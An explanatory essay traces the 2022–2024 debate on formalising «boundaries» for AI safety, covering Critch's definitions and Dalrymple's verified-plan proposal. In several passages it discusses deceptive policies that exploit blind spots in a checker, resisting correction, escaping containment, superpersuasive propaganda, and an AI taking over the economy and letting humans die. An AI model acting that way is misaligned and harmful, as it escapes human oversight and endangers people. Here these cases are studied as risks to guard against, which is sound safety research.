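A bigger problem is that the condition is too easy to meet. If the environment never touches the viscera or the actions directly, then a decision rule that restates the laws of nature for that piece of the world fits perfectly whatever happens, including death. The condition can distinguish a living cell from one whose membrane has burst, because the water outside then acts directly on the chemistry inside, infiltration rises, and every rule starts to fail. But a cell that dies within an intact membrane still follows the laws of nature, so the rule still fits. To exclude this case, one has to restrict the rules to those that describe the living cell and would stop being true of the dead one. Critch said that his choice of rules was not crucial to the post, but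 it seems crucial to this part of it.

A stone meets the definition for a similar reason, since "stay as you are" is a decision rule that fits it well and perpetuates itself. Friston's school had the same problem with a pair of pendulums, which also met its criteria.

Critch's definition also takes the split into four parts as given. His formulas can be used to grade a proposed boundary, but someone has to choose a sensible split first. For example, if one assigns the whole universe to V and A and leaves P and E with only one possible state each, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, so the universe counts as having a perfect boundary even though nothing lies outside it.

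### Crossings that are not violations

Living things routinely open their boundaries to each other. Critch's example is two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, single-celled creatures that can exchange DNA. If Alex's decision rule leads it to open up for the exchange in a way that lets Bailey's rule keep working, and Bailey's rule also leads it to open, then DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it, because the crossing happens in accordance with Bailey's own decision rule.

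This agrees well with how people think about consent, but Critch did not turn it into a formula, and the amount of infiltration cannot serve as one. If Bailey's surface lets the DNA in step by step, the passive boundary accounts for what happens next, and infiltration may be zero. If the DNA arrives inside within a single time step, infiltration is positive even though Bailey opened up. The same ambiguity arises with force. A bullet meets the skin before it reaches the heart, so with short enough time steps, the state of the skin explains the state of the heart a moment later, and infiltration stays at zero even though the bullet kills the victim.

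*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a boundary violation more simply, as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket. Taken literally, this definition would not count the bullet as a violation. One reader of that post similarly objected that knowing an attacker can reach you only through your senses helps little, since a clever enough attacker needs no other route. The paramecia example suggests a better test, which is whether the system's decision rule survives the crossing, but that test depends on first picking a rule that describes the living system and not its remains.

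Critch speculated that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for such crossings, and he thought it might be possible to prove a theorem about this.

### What Critch took from active inference and what he rejected

After finishing his second draft, Critch came across a 2022 book on active inference by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, with a diagram almost identical to his own. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) had already used Friston's four groups of states, separating sensory from active states by whether external states influence them directly. *Causal blankets* (2020), by Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, writes out the equations of motion that the active-inference literature had come to use. In these equations, internal and active states change without direct input from external states, and external and sensory states change without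 direct input from internal ones. The four direct influences they exclude are the four arrows missing from Critch's diagram, which came two years later.

Critch found the convergence encouraging. But he built his version from scratch, using Pearl's causal diagrams, because he could not tell from Friston's writings what counted as a decision, an inference or an action. He also thought it was a crucial mistake to assume that a living system minimises free energy, and gave three reasons.

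Many organisms settle for what is good enough and do not minimise anything. An organism trying to minimise energy would also miss chances to bargain. Competitors who agree to end a draining struggle can use the energy they save on other things they care about, but a theory in which everyone only minimises does not allow for such a deal. Finally, Critch doubted that organisms exist because they avoid surprise. He thought it more likely that they exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers.

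The second reason depends on reading free energy as something like physical energy. In Friston's theory, free energy is a bound on surprise, so the objection does not quite apply as stated. The third reason is the one that shaped Critch's own definition. It has the weakness already described, which is that without a restriction on the rules, a stone also counts as something that "keeps working as a decision-maker".

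Critch's version does avoid one fault of the usual Markov blanket. Rosas and colleagues explain that the standard condition compares the inside with the outside at a single instant. It requires that the two be independent given the present state of the blanket, which means that anything they have in common must show up in the blanket right now:

I(V; E) ≤ I(V; A, P)

Old memories do not count as infiltration, because Critch compares the present with the next step and takes the present viscera as given. A woman who remembers the street where she grew up shares information with that street, even though nothing in her eyes or on her skin currently reflects it, but that information is already part of her present viscera.

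The same paper points to a remaining gap. Suppose a single random event sets one bit in the viscera and one in the environment during the same step. Neither side's present state helps to predict the other's next state, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. Yet the inside and the outside now match, even though nothing passed through the boundary. Rosas and colleagues measure this leftover dependence separately. They say it can come from observing a system too rarely, or from behaviour that belongs to the whole and not to either half. They also say that a system with a lot of it is poorly described in terms of perception and action.

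Biologists had also come close to the formula for infiltration. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, wanted a procedure that could pick out individuals, whether cells, ant colonies or societies, from measurements alone. Writing S for the state of a candidate individual, they measure how far it falls short of being "informationally closed" by

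I(S′; E | S).

If S contains V, A and P, this measure differs from Critch's infiltration only in how it treats perception. Krakauer and colleagues count all new information that reaches the system, including what it sees and hears. Critch drops P′ from the left-hand side, so infiltration counts only what gets past perception. This makes his definition better suited to protecting people, because they don't want to be prevented from seeing.

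Krakauer and colleagues were ahead in another respect, because they propose a search that adds variables to the candidate until doing so no longer helps predict its future. They also state explicitly that informational closure does not require causal independence, only that the system could have predicted whatever the environment did to it.

Critch also compared his definition with functional decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's proposal that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of every copy of its own algorithm. Such an agent draws its boundary around all the places in the world that run the same function. Critch thought this promising for cooperation, but he noted that two nearly identical programs would still need a boundary, this time in the space of possible algorithms, to determine whether they count as the same function.

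### Garrabrant's response

The most substantial reply came from Garrabrant, who called the post "my favorite thing I have read on lesswrong in the last year". He agreed that a boundary only partly screens the viscera off from the environment, and that an agent needs to work to maintain it. He learned from the post how much direction matters. He had been thinking of the separation as symmetric, with inside and outside interchangeable, though he already knew this was a mistake.

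He then listed what he would change. He thought of the boundary as the overlap between the organism and the environment, belonging to both. He would define the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment. Under this definition the two parts may overlap, which Critch's split does not allow for. He also suggested a version based on where the agent itself thinks it acts and perceives, in which case some of the boundary might be neither active nor passive.

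Critch answered that he had called the active boundary the part controlled *primarily* by the viscera, which leaves room for some influence from outside. He proposed taking a list of fine-grained features of the boundary and using Shapley values to assign each one to A or P. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides credit among contributors by adding them one at a time, in every possible order, and giving each the average difference it makes. A feature goes to A if the viscera get more of the credit for it, and to P if the environment does.

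Garrabrant conceded that he had been responding to an older draft, but he still found it unrealistic to force every feature into one part or the other, and he called the approach "a little too approximate to my taste". Some parts of a boundary seem to be under the control of both sides, or of neither. For example, a door with one bolt inside and another outside opens only when both people draw their bolts. The Shapley value gives each side exactly half the credit, so one has to put the door in A or P arbitrarily. Critch's rule always produces a split, as Critch said, but for features like this the split does not correspond to anything.

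His other two objections were more fundamental. He disliked treating V, A, P and E as physical nodes in a diagram, and wanted to think of them as discoverable features of the world. He admitted that he had no replacement, because his own framework, Finite Factored Sets, could not yet express the direction in which information flows. The objection to physical nodes applies less to Critch's text than it might seem, since Critch allowed the four parts to be abstract. But Critch did start from a given split, and Garrabrant argued in *Boundaries vs Frames* that half the problem is already solved if the world comes divided into objects.

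Garrabrant also objected to how Critch's model treats time, with each system persisting through a single sequence of moments shared by the whole world. He thought that time and boundaries were both mostly about screening off (the past from the future, and the inside from the outside), so a good theory should explain them together rather than assume time in order to define boundaries. He suggested that the history of an agent's development might be part of its boundary. He acknowledged that this was hard to act on, and added that using simple notions of time to say something interesting about boundaries was better than saying nothing.

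In the same post, he explained the two leaks in ordinary terms. Keeping outside features from controlling the inside means maintaining free will, and keeping information inside means maintaining privacy.

Another commenter objected more to the theory's starting point than to its mathematics. He wrote that boundaries help people coordinate, but that people who rely on them too much end up lonely, like drivers so used to their cars that they never get out. He asked how the theory would handle a baby, who has no boundary before conception and gains one gradually over perhaps fifteen or twenty years, or a dying person who gradually loses control. Critch's formulas use the same four state spaces at every moment, so they can describe a boundary weakening but not one coming into being.

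## What boundaries were to be used for: two proposals, December 2022 to February 2024

Two proposals for using boundaries appeared in December 2022, soon after Critch published his formal definition. Critch, who was looking for general rules for how people and AI systems could deal with each other, reexamined well-known problems in AI alignment and tried to show that many of them involve one system crossing another's boundary. David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, wanted a formal condition that a computer could use to check an AI system's plans, and he would have settled for one that kept people alive.

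### Alignment problems in terms of boundaries

In *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, Critch (2022) went through six problem areas that readers had rated by interest in an earlier vote. He avoided writing that people *prefer* an AI system to respect their boundaries, because he wanted to treat boundaries as more basic than preferences.

Critch considered two of the problems, preference plasticity and corrigibility, together. Preference plasticity is the fact that people's preferences change, which makes it unclear what an AI system should align with. Corrigibility means that a system cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Critch saw the two as mirror images, since one concerns AI systems changing people and the other people changing AI systems.

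In his account, a corrigible system must open its own boundary, so that people can reach into its processing to shut it down, stop an action or rewrite its code. It must also leave people's boundaries alone while they decide whether to do so, which means not tampering with what they see, do or think in a way that makes them less able to decide. Garrabrant suggested adding this second requirement, which rules out a system that lets its engineers switch it off but has persuaded them never to want to.

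Critch concluded that a solution to corrigibility would state how and when a system should open up, but he did not supply one. Any solution would have to limit who the system opens up to, because a system open to everyone is open to thieves and saboteurs.

Critch had even less theory to draw on for preference plasticity. Bayes' theorem describes how new evidence should change a belief, but nobody has a comparable rule for preferences. He suspected that beliefs and preferences mostly "slosh around" between people who live near each other, and that this helps to hold societies together. He compared this to an embryo, whose cells build a body by opening and closing channels to their neighbours, and hoped to use the same principles to work out when people should let others change their minds. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that an embryo's cells share almost all their genes and live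 or die together, whereas someone trying to change your preferences may want something from you.

Mesa-optimizers are trained models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal they were trained for. Critch described three nested loops: the innermost is the model running, the middle is training, and the outermost is people trying different ways of specifying what they want. Problems arise when an inner loop learns to break an abstraction that an outer loop depends on.

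He made this exact with the Markov chain from his October post. Let W be the full state of the world, with transition function T, and let W′ be somebody's simplified picture of it, with its own transition function T′. The function Abstr turns a full state into a simplified one. The picture is useful if

T′(Abstr(w)) ≈ Abstr(T(w)).

Simplifying the world and then predicting should give about the same result as letting the world run on and then simplifying. A driver, for example, thinks of her car as something that slows down when she presses the brake pedal. She can ignore everything under the bonnet as long as the pedal keeps working that way. If the brakes start to depend on some detail of the wiring that she left out, she can no longer use her simplified picture to choose her actions for their effects. Critch counts this as a kind of boundary violation, even though nothing has touched her.

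This greatly broadens the idea of a boundary. Inventors routinely break other people's abstractions, usually without wronging anyone, so one would still need a way to identify the harmful cases. Critch proposed respect for boundaries at each of the three levels as the remedy, but did not say how to train a model to have it.

Critch's clearest argument for putting boundaries before preferences concerns containment, the attempt to confine an AI system to a few output channels. He advised defining the box by the flow of information, whereas some people had suggested that a well-aligned system would stay in its box because people preferred it to. Two observers can often agree on where a boundary lies by counting bits of mutual information, but they can only infer a preference from behaviour. He also expected boundaries to play a special part in bargaining because each side can see where the other's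 boundary is.

The difference is not absolute, because a program's preferences may be visible in its source code, and observers must agree on the variables before they count bits.

Critch's most practical suggestion was "scoped consequentialism", in which an agent pursues a goal within a scope that limits what it may consider and use. An agent that judges actions only by their results has reason, for many goals, to resist correction or escape from its box. Most human jobs have both a goal and a scope. An electrician's goal may be to repair your thermostat, and her scope covers the parts of your home and life that she may consider and use in doing it. If she rigs the thermostat to send messages to your mother from your email account, she has gone outside her scope, even though she has worked only on electrical equipment. Critch wanted the boundaries to be approximate because nobody minds small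 departures, such as a joke about a phone call she overhears. He thought it a mistake to combine goal and scope into a single number for the agent to maximise, because the scope also restricts how the agent works and what it thinks about.

He applied the same idea to systems that optimise too hard. "Enough" would often mean enough to keep a living system going, such as enough food for a person or enough money for a business. "Too much" would often mean violating another living system's boundary, for instance by moving a company's money without permission or destroying a park to build a road.

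### Would other agents respect boundaries of their own accord?

A shared norm would make all this easier. Critch had already guessed in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that one could prove a theorem about living systems developing standard protocols for opening up to each other. He extended the guess to civilisations that never meet in *Acausal normalcy* (March 2023).

Acausal trade is a hypothetical kind of cooperation between parties that cannot communicate. Each does something the other wants because each can work out how the other would reason. Critch thought deals with any single partner mattered less than the norms that a great many civilisations would reach by thinking about what they would all agree on. He proposed respect for boundaries as a likely example, and defined it as approaching a boundary only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under this norm, aliens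 should get our consent before visiting Earth.

As evidence, Critch cited most people's intuition that "You should get my consent before entering my home" is a deeper rule than one about copying each season's fashions. He attributed this to the boundary in the first rule and said he would leave the full argument for another time.

He did answer the worry that such reasoning goes round in circles, with each party waiting to see what the others decide. He relied on a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Write ☐x for "there is a proof of x", and let x be the statement that everyone keeps some norm. Suppose the parties are disposed to keep the norm as soon as they can prove that a proof of x would lead to x. The rest takes six lines:

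1. x → (☐x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. ☐x → ☐(☐x → x), because line 1 has a proof, so a proof of x gives a proof of the bracket.
3. ☐(☐x → x) → x, which is the parties' disposition.
4. ☐x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ☐(☐x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The circular reasoning therefore reaches a conclusion without an endless regress. But x can be any statement, so the same six lines would also establish a norm of copying fashions among parties disposed to adopt it. Any support for boundaries in particular must come from line 3, the assumption about what the parties are like. Critch made this assumption because he thought that beings who think about norms could not exist without boundaries, and so would probably find the norm agreeable.

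A later reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* found this plausible but far from clear, and wrote that Critch had produced little compelling mathematics for it. The reviewer pointed out that, for all we know, most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals. A civilisation with little to fear from others also has less reason to be nice to them, and it might not regard humans as advanced enough to count. Critch strongly suspected that AI systems would not discover and obey such norms automatically, and he said that his post did not offer a complete solution to AI safety.

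*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, a post from May 2023, tries to support the conjecture with the example of a poker player who pretends to match a bet without putting in the full amount, to see how the others react. If the table tolerates this, honest players leave for a table that does not, so the tables that protect people's hidden thoughts do better over time. The post compares this with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. It contains no worked model, and the mechanism depends on players being able to move to another table. Humans could not leave if a far more powerful AI system ignored their boundaries.

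### The Open Agency Architecture

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft from December 2022, Dalrymple asked how to build a system powerful enough to end the period of acute danger from AI without creating worse dangers of its own. He proposed a design that does not require AI systems to accept any norm. It separates three jobs that a single trained network might otherwise do together. One part of the system builds a model of the world and helps people state what they want, another searches for plans within that model, and a third acts.

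People would have to understand the world model about as well as they understand existing science. Because nobody knows the right probabilities for everything, the model would contain a range of probability distributions, and a plan would pass only if it did well enough under the worst of them. AI systems could help find a proof that a plan met this standard, but a separate checker would verify the proof.

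This depends on several hypotheses, and boundaries belong to the one Dalrymple named the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. ("Deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions.) Let h be a finite history of the world and let f₁, …, fₙ be features of it that people can understand, each scored so that 0 is best. The hypothesis has two parts:

- If fᵢ(h) is close to 0 for every i, humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe.
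- With technology that science can reach, some plan very probably keeps every fᵢ(h) at 0.

Each extra prohibition makes the first part more likely to hold and the second part less likely. A rule that nothing may ever affect anybody would be hard to satisfy even briefly, while "no nuclear explosions" is easy to state but leaves out most of the ways people could die.

Dalrymple was optimistic largely because Critch and Garrabrant had begun to formalise boundaries as a natural abstraction, a concept that very different minds would arrive at because of how the world is arranged. In a January 2023 comment reproduced in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite target. He thought it far less ambitious than human values as a whole, and less unnatural for an AI system than corrigibility.

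Critch's formula does not quite fit the hypothesis as it stands. Infiltration is an average over everything that might happen, while each feature fᵢ has to score a single history. One could instead score each step by comparing how likely the person's next inner state and actions were with and without knowledge of the environment:

log₂ [ Pr(V′, A′ | V, A, P, E) / Pr(V′, A′ | V, A, P) ]

The average of this quantity is the infiltration at that step. But Dalrymple's world model contains many probability distributions, and each would give a different score, so one would also have to choose which to use.

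### Checking what a system does, whatever it wants

Dalrymple differed most clearly from Critch on mesa-optimizers. In *Reframing inner alignment*, published three days before Critch's post, Dalrymple (2022) argued against trying to detect bad goals inside a network. He preferred first to find a function J that scores a complete policy, including what it would do in situations that never come up in training, and then to find a policy that provably scores close to the maximum. A dangerous deceptive policy must do something bad in at least some possible history, so a J that takes every history into account will give it a lower score, whatever is happening inside the network. Boundaries were his candidate for the core safety property to check, and he hoped they would still make sense if the AI system's own concepts were alien and kept changing.

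Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, replied that there are very probably policies that exploit blind spots in J and do harm while still scoring well on it. Dalrymple agreed that this was true of most scoring functions. He said that avoiding it would require discovering natural abstractions that reliably identify at least the worst outcomes. The definition of a boundary would therefore have to be very reliable, but Critch's measure can fail to detect even a bullet, and a powerful search for high-scoring plans is good at finding such gaps.

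Another commenter, Erik Jenner, worried about errors in the world model. An AI system might behave well in every situation the model contains, then behave badly once it notices that it is in the real world. Dalrymple answered with a bound that he guessed was roughly right. If the model puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and the total variation distance between the model and reality is 1%, the real chance is at most 1.1%. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The bound holds if the distance is measured between the distributions of histories that the chosen plan would produce in the model and in reality. A model may be accurate for ordinary behaviour but badly wrong about a strange plan found by a search, which is one reason Dalrymple wanted to check plans against a set of models.

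Many readers found the plan hard to follow, and two of them, Kolly and Segerie, wrote a longer explanation, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread. In their account, language models would help people write their wishes in the formal language of the world model, mostly as prohibitions on violating Markov blankets. Other models would look for situations in which every prohibition held and people were still unhappy. Dalrymple chose not to have the plan protect people from cancer because treating it would conflict with preserving the boundary.

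He compared the idea to protecting your hearing. You can be confident that your ears are safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. The analogy suits a hazard that reaches people by one route and can be controlled through one variable. The hypothesis is supposed to answer whether human survival depends on so few variables. Kolly and Segerie also noted that Dalrymple was confident of finding conditions good enough for a few weeks, while the system might have great influence for decades.

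A reviewer of their post mostly doubted other parts of the plan, such as whether anyone could build a good enough simulation of the world or prove the relevant properties within it. The reviewer asked for concrete cases, such as how to prove that a factory making robots was safe.

### The problem list of August 2023

By August 2023 Dalrymple had set out thirteen obstacles and his answer to each, in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. The list outlived the original plan, which became a British government research programme. A survey of the whole field, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), takes its set of problems from it. Several of the obstacles are ones that Critch had restated the previous December:

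| Problem | Critch's approach | Dalrymple's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | The system opens its boundary to people and leaves theirs alone | A shutdown timer in place of a shutdown button |
| Mesa-optimizers | Respect for boundaries in running, training and goal-setting | Proof that the system's behaviour meets the specification |
| Containment | Define the box by information flow | Keep the system in a verified box and limit the complexity of the plans that come out |
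| Mild optimization | Stop at enough for a living system, and do not violate others' boundaries | Cap the required chance of success, say at 98%, and penalise departures from the status quo |

The cap is there because a system can nearly always make success slightly more likely by acquiring more power. If the target is a 98% chance of success, the system has no reason to take over the power grid to reach 99%.

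Boundaries appear by name under only one obstacle. Some people imagine superintelligent systems resolving their differences by bargaining to merge their values, but Dalrymple thought humans could not be full parties to such a deal. He would instead contain the systems and accept only plans for limited tasks that provably respected, among other things, "the natural boundaries of humans", so the systems would not need to value people for their own sake. Critch had started with bargaining because he wanted to know what secures each party's place in a negotiation, whereas Dalrymple's plan would protect people without making them parties to one.

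One commenter asked how a specification could, without containing all of human values, rule out an AI system that produces arguments so persuasive that they make everyone effectively insane. Dalrymple replied that the boxed system would only be able to argue that a plan met the specification, and that its world model would be deliberately vague about how people respond to things. He said these limits, along with the penalty for departing from the status quo, would steer it away from propaganda. The commenter asked how he would measure such departures, given that any useful action changes the future in countless small ways. Boundaries, as Critch defined them, are not much help here. Words enter through the eyes and ears, which belong to the passive boundary, so even the most destructive speech is not infiltration. Critch's second requirement for corrigibility has the same gap, since it forbids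 a system to interfere with people's thinking but gives no test for when talking to them becomes interference.

### Boundary protocols and the surgeon

By early 2024, people were using the word "boundaries" for several different projects. Lakin and Dalrymple (2024) tried to distinguish them in a dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*

Dalrymple said his ultimate goal was to formalise three rules taken from the moral philosopher Garrett Cullity, against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. For the last, he suggested that one could use boundaries to find the humans in a world model and then treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if the AI system could predict them so well that it would otherwise model them as background characters. Lakin had considered a similar problem. He wrote that if you could simulate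 someone's brain from a detailed scan, they would no longer be sovereign from your point of view, and the abstraction would no longer work.

According to Lakin, Garrabrant cared less about people's boundaries in particular than about boundaries as a way of keeping causes local and the world predictable. Dalrymple recalled that Garrabrant objected to building time into the definition, and he also called Critch's single worldwide clock clearly inadequate. Dalrymple leaned towards a partial order, in which one event comes before another only if it could have influenced it, and events too far apart to affect each other have no order. He thought this might be enough for his purposes, but would not have been shocked if Garrabrant's more radical approach turned out to be necessary.

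Critch wanted "boundary protocols", procedures by which one agent may properly cross another's boundary. Dalrymple used surgery to show why these matter. A patient may consent to be cut open to have a cancerous tumour removed, but an overzealous protector of boundaries without such protocols would stop the blade at her skin, and neither she nor the surgeon could override it.

This problem is more serious than the earlier admission that the plan would not cure cancer. Dalrymple's features describe what happens in the world, regardless of who does it, so a system could use them to protect people from violence. For the same reason, a surgeon's cut would count as a violation, just as a mugger's would. One could avoid this by judging the AI system only on its own actions, as Dalrymple had suggested doing for an initial period while it built large-scale infrastructure, but the system would then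 have no duty to stop the mugger.

Dalrymple said that Critch's full vision, if it worked, would be strictly better than his own, but that he could not see how to fill in the mathematics. Surgery illustrates the difficulty. The patient has agreed to have a particular surgeon remove a particular tumour on a particular day. If he also removes a healthy kidney, the cut may look much the same from outside, but he has done something terrible. Infiltration depends on what happens to her body and how predictable it was, whereas a protocol also has to represent what she agreed to, whether she understood it and whether anyone forced her. Critch's October example of the two paramecia came closest to doing this, but it had no formula either.

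A reader of the dialogue posting as miyazono thought some boundaries would have to be chosen. Property lines and the powers of a town depend on law and custom, so one could adopt the boundaries that the law already protects, which would also make such a system easier to introduce. Even bodily boundaries raise hard questions, such as when a baby gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia is always a violation, and how much alcohol one may serve someone. He guessed that boundaries found in nature might still be enough for preserving life, which was all Dalrymple needed at first.

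### Harm that crosses no boundary

Respecting boundaries may not be enough to preserve life, however. In a comment on Lakin's compilation, one reader imagined an AI system that takes over the entire economy and waits until people can no longer run civilisation by themselves. It then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive, and everyone dies without the system having crossed anyone's boundary.

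Lakin answered that a broken promise is itself a violation. If Alice makes Bob a promise, she gives him something of hers, and he plans around it. Taking it back on terms they never agreed to is theft. So an AI system that agreed to support humanity and then stopped would be stealing from it.

Lakin's answer works only if there was an agreement. A system could take over one industry after another because it was cheaper, without promising to continue. The answer also loses much of what made boundaries attractive. Critch preferred them to preferences because observers could find them by measuring the flow of information, which would not let observers find a promise.

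As a second counterexample, the same reader said that most people would have approved of killing Hitler in 1940. Lakin wondered whether the theory would need a rule such as "minimize net boundary violations", but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism and did not pursue the question further. The reader expected that people could formalise membranes well enough, but objected that no simple rule of conduct follows from them. He thought boundaries were an important means of working out how to behave, but that an AI system that treated preserving them as the goal could do great wrong.

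Dalrymple largely accepted this. In the February dialogue he agreed with Lakin that protecting boundaries would not be sufficient, and that a specification would probably need separate entries for things like clean water and clean air. He had once joked about a clumsy AI system that removes oxygen from the atmosphere because it is corrosive, without accounting for humans' need for it. In his original draft he had already called for a "baseline minimum of good things", such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. A condition like that would rule out the system that lets people starve, but it depends on someone listing what people need.

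The proof of safety would also have to cover what happens to people after the system has stopped. Dalrymple's plans run for a limited time and end with a shutdown. If people have come to depend on the system for food and power, a scheduled shutdown could do the same harm as a deliberate betrayal.

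## Community posts and the dispute over Markov blankets, 2023 and 2024

By early 2023, writing on boundaries was scattered across Critch's sequence, a start-up's business plan, Dalrymple's draft and many comment threads. In April, Lakin (2023) began gathering it by creating a tag for the subject on LessWrong, the forum where most of it had appeared. On 3 May he published the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, in which he called boundaries a booming subtopic.

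### Contributors and neighbours

The compilation makes the subject look busier than it was. Dalrymple, Critch, Garrabrant and Miller each get a section. The first three were developing the idea themselves, while Miller worked on secure software, and Lakin connected that work to Critch's. Lakin then lists Wentworth and Vladimir Nesov as interested researchers. Wentworth thought that understanding agents required understanding boundaries first, and trainees on a programme he taught had done exercises on boundaries in December 2022. Nesov is included because of three comments. At the end Lakin lists "miscellaneous connections", including Vanessa Kosoy's research on detecting agents and the Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies agents with causal diagrams. These people had their own agendas, which happened to overlap with his.

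The tag came to cover about fifty posts. Lakin, who posted as Chipmonk, wrote twelve of them alone, and Critch wrote six. Another six are older than Critch's first post. Lakin also attached the tag to two essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

Wentworth mostly contributed questions. In a comment that the compilation reproduces, he asked whether boundaries and modules appear by default in complex systems or only under some pressure, such as natural selection or neural network training. He also asked why living things are so modular, whether trained networks are too, and how many bits of optimisation it takes to create or maintain a boundary.

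One reader of the compilation answered the first question with a result by Dalton Sakthivadivel, who found that sparse couplings, where most parts of a system do not affect each other directly, are ubiquitous in systems with many dimensions. The question matters for safety because, if boundaries are that common, a method that detects them may find many that nobody cares about, and protecting people will require a second test to identify their boundaries.

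### "Boundary" or "membrane"

Lakin also argued for a different term in *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone*, which he co-wrote in May 2023. The post describes two ways listeners kept misunderstanding “boundaries”. Some thought of the boundaries people set in relationships, such as not being yelled at, a confusion to which Lakin had lost all of December. Others thought of any line that marks a limit, such as a border on a map. The intended kind of boundary needs upkeep, unlike a line on a map. A bacterium has to maintain its membrane or die, and a country's army has to defend its territory.

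Critch had considered using "membranes" in his title but decided against it because he wanted the association with social norms. He replied that LessWrong's readers, and effective altruists in particular, paid too little attention to how often norms are about crossing boundaries. He hoped to replace the idea that social norms are boundaries with the more precise idea that norms often govern when and how to cross a boundary. When people got confused, he too switched to "membrane" or "causal separation".

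Another reader pointed out that people sometimes defend their social boundaries by ostracising whoever crosses them, or even by threatening violence. The reply was that enforcement cannot be enough, because someone could then draw their own boundary around another person and shoot anyone they disliked who tried to talk to that person. On this view, people have natural sovereignty over themselves, and the evidence is that others fail when they try to control them but can easily control a rock. This is a poor test for AI safety, because a sufficiently capable AI system could control people about as easily as people control rocks. By this test, people would then lose their sovereignty just when they needed it.

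The tag ended up with both words in its name.

### Consent in software

Allison Duettmann approached boundaries from the field of security, where practitioners build them. Her *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* (April 2023) is part of a series on security and cryptography. With Miller and Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, she treats AI alignment as a problem of secure cooperation between people and AI systems.

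In the object-capability model, one part of a program can act on another only by sending it a request, and the receiver's own code determines what happens next. For example, a database program that needs a list sorted sends the list a request for a sorted copy. Duettmann compares this to consent.

Requests are also risky for whoever makes them, because the receiver usually needs some authority to carry them out. A courier who has the key to your house so that he can collect a parcel can steal everything you own, whereas the worst he can do if you hand him the parcel is lose or damage it. Security engineers call limiting access in this way the principle of least authority. The limit still holds when the task is delegated, since the clerk who takes your parcel can pass it to a driver, who then has power over only the parcel. Neither of them needs to know why you are sending it.

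These are working examples of the boundary protocols that Critch wanted but had no mathematics for. Duettmann asked how to extend his formalism to cover spoken consent, an administrator's login and the fixed set of requests that a program accepts from outside. Dalrymple liked many of her ideas.

The principle of least authority describes well what the surgery patient in Dalrymple's example agrees to, which is the removal of one tumour. In a well-built program, an object cannot act on another object it has no reference to, but a surgeon can still touch the patient's kidney because no underlying mechanism enforces the agreement. People also differ from software objects in that a clever enough speaker may talk them into almost anything. Duettmann thought existing protocols could at least suggest good initial conditions, which people and AI systems would then keep renegotiating.

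One reader suggested that an agent commits a violation if its behaviour makes other agents worse at predicting, and therefore planning, their own future. This rule would count a surprise party as a violation but might not count a prison with a strict timetable as one.

In July 2023 the Foresight Institute invited sixty researchers, engineers and funders to the Internet Archive in San Francisco for a two-day workshop on cryptography, security and AI. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) lists Lakin among the participants. One working group was called "Formalising Boundaries Empirically". According to the Foresight Institute's summary of its discussion, *Working Group 3*, the group wanted definitions that people could understand and machines could act on. It discussed many kinds of boundaries, from cellular to emotional, and considered both finding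 Markov blankets from correlations in data and describing boundaries well enough for people to recognise and respect them.

Despite its title, the summary reports no data or experiments. The group also proposed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its behaviour. That would be practical, but the model would learn what raters approve of, and Critch had hoped to avoid relying on preferences of this kind. Participants voted for the most promising projects, and the winners were automatic maps of arguments, private AI assistants and ways to prevent AI systems from colluding. Duettmann and colleagues listed the boundaries group under "other project presentations".

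### Safety as an unbroken membrane

Lakin's proposal, *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (May 2023), grew out of Dalrymple's plan. "MVP" is start-up jargon for "minimum viable product". Lakin quotes Dalrymple's view that a world with new and alien AI systems would need a "night watchman" that can credibly threaten force, and whose only job might be to defend boundaries, including those of aggressors.

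In January 2024, Lakin (2024) gave a fuller version in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, suggesting that one could largely define an agent's safety as the preservation of its membrane. A bacterium lives only while its membrane holds, and a mind keeps its integrity only while it can resist manipulation. So you can respect a bacterium without knowing what it prefers. Lakin meant this as a bare minimum. An intact membrane would keep you safe and in charge of what is inside it, but would not make good things happen to you outside it. He invited readers to find harms that do not breach a membrane.

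The first commenter asked what "piercing" meant and supplied seven test cases. Dalrymple's answer contains the most careful definition of a violation from this period. Take an abstract model M of a person, in which the world reaches her only through her boundary. Then take M⁺, the best model that uses the same division into parts but lets influences cross the boundary in any way at all. In symbols, an action a pierces the boundary if

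gap(a) > gap(without a), where gap = prediction error of M − prediction error of M⁺.

So an action is a violation if describing the person as having a working boundary is less accurate than it would have been without the action.

| Case | Does it pierce? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting you by speaking | Probably not | Speech uses the ordinary route through the senses, unless the sound does damage |
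| Destroying all your food | Almost surely not | A specification must require food and water separately |
| Keeping a cure from you when you are dying | Definitely not | Failing to help leaves things as they were |
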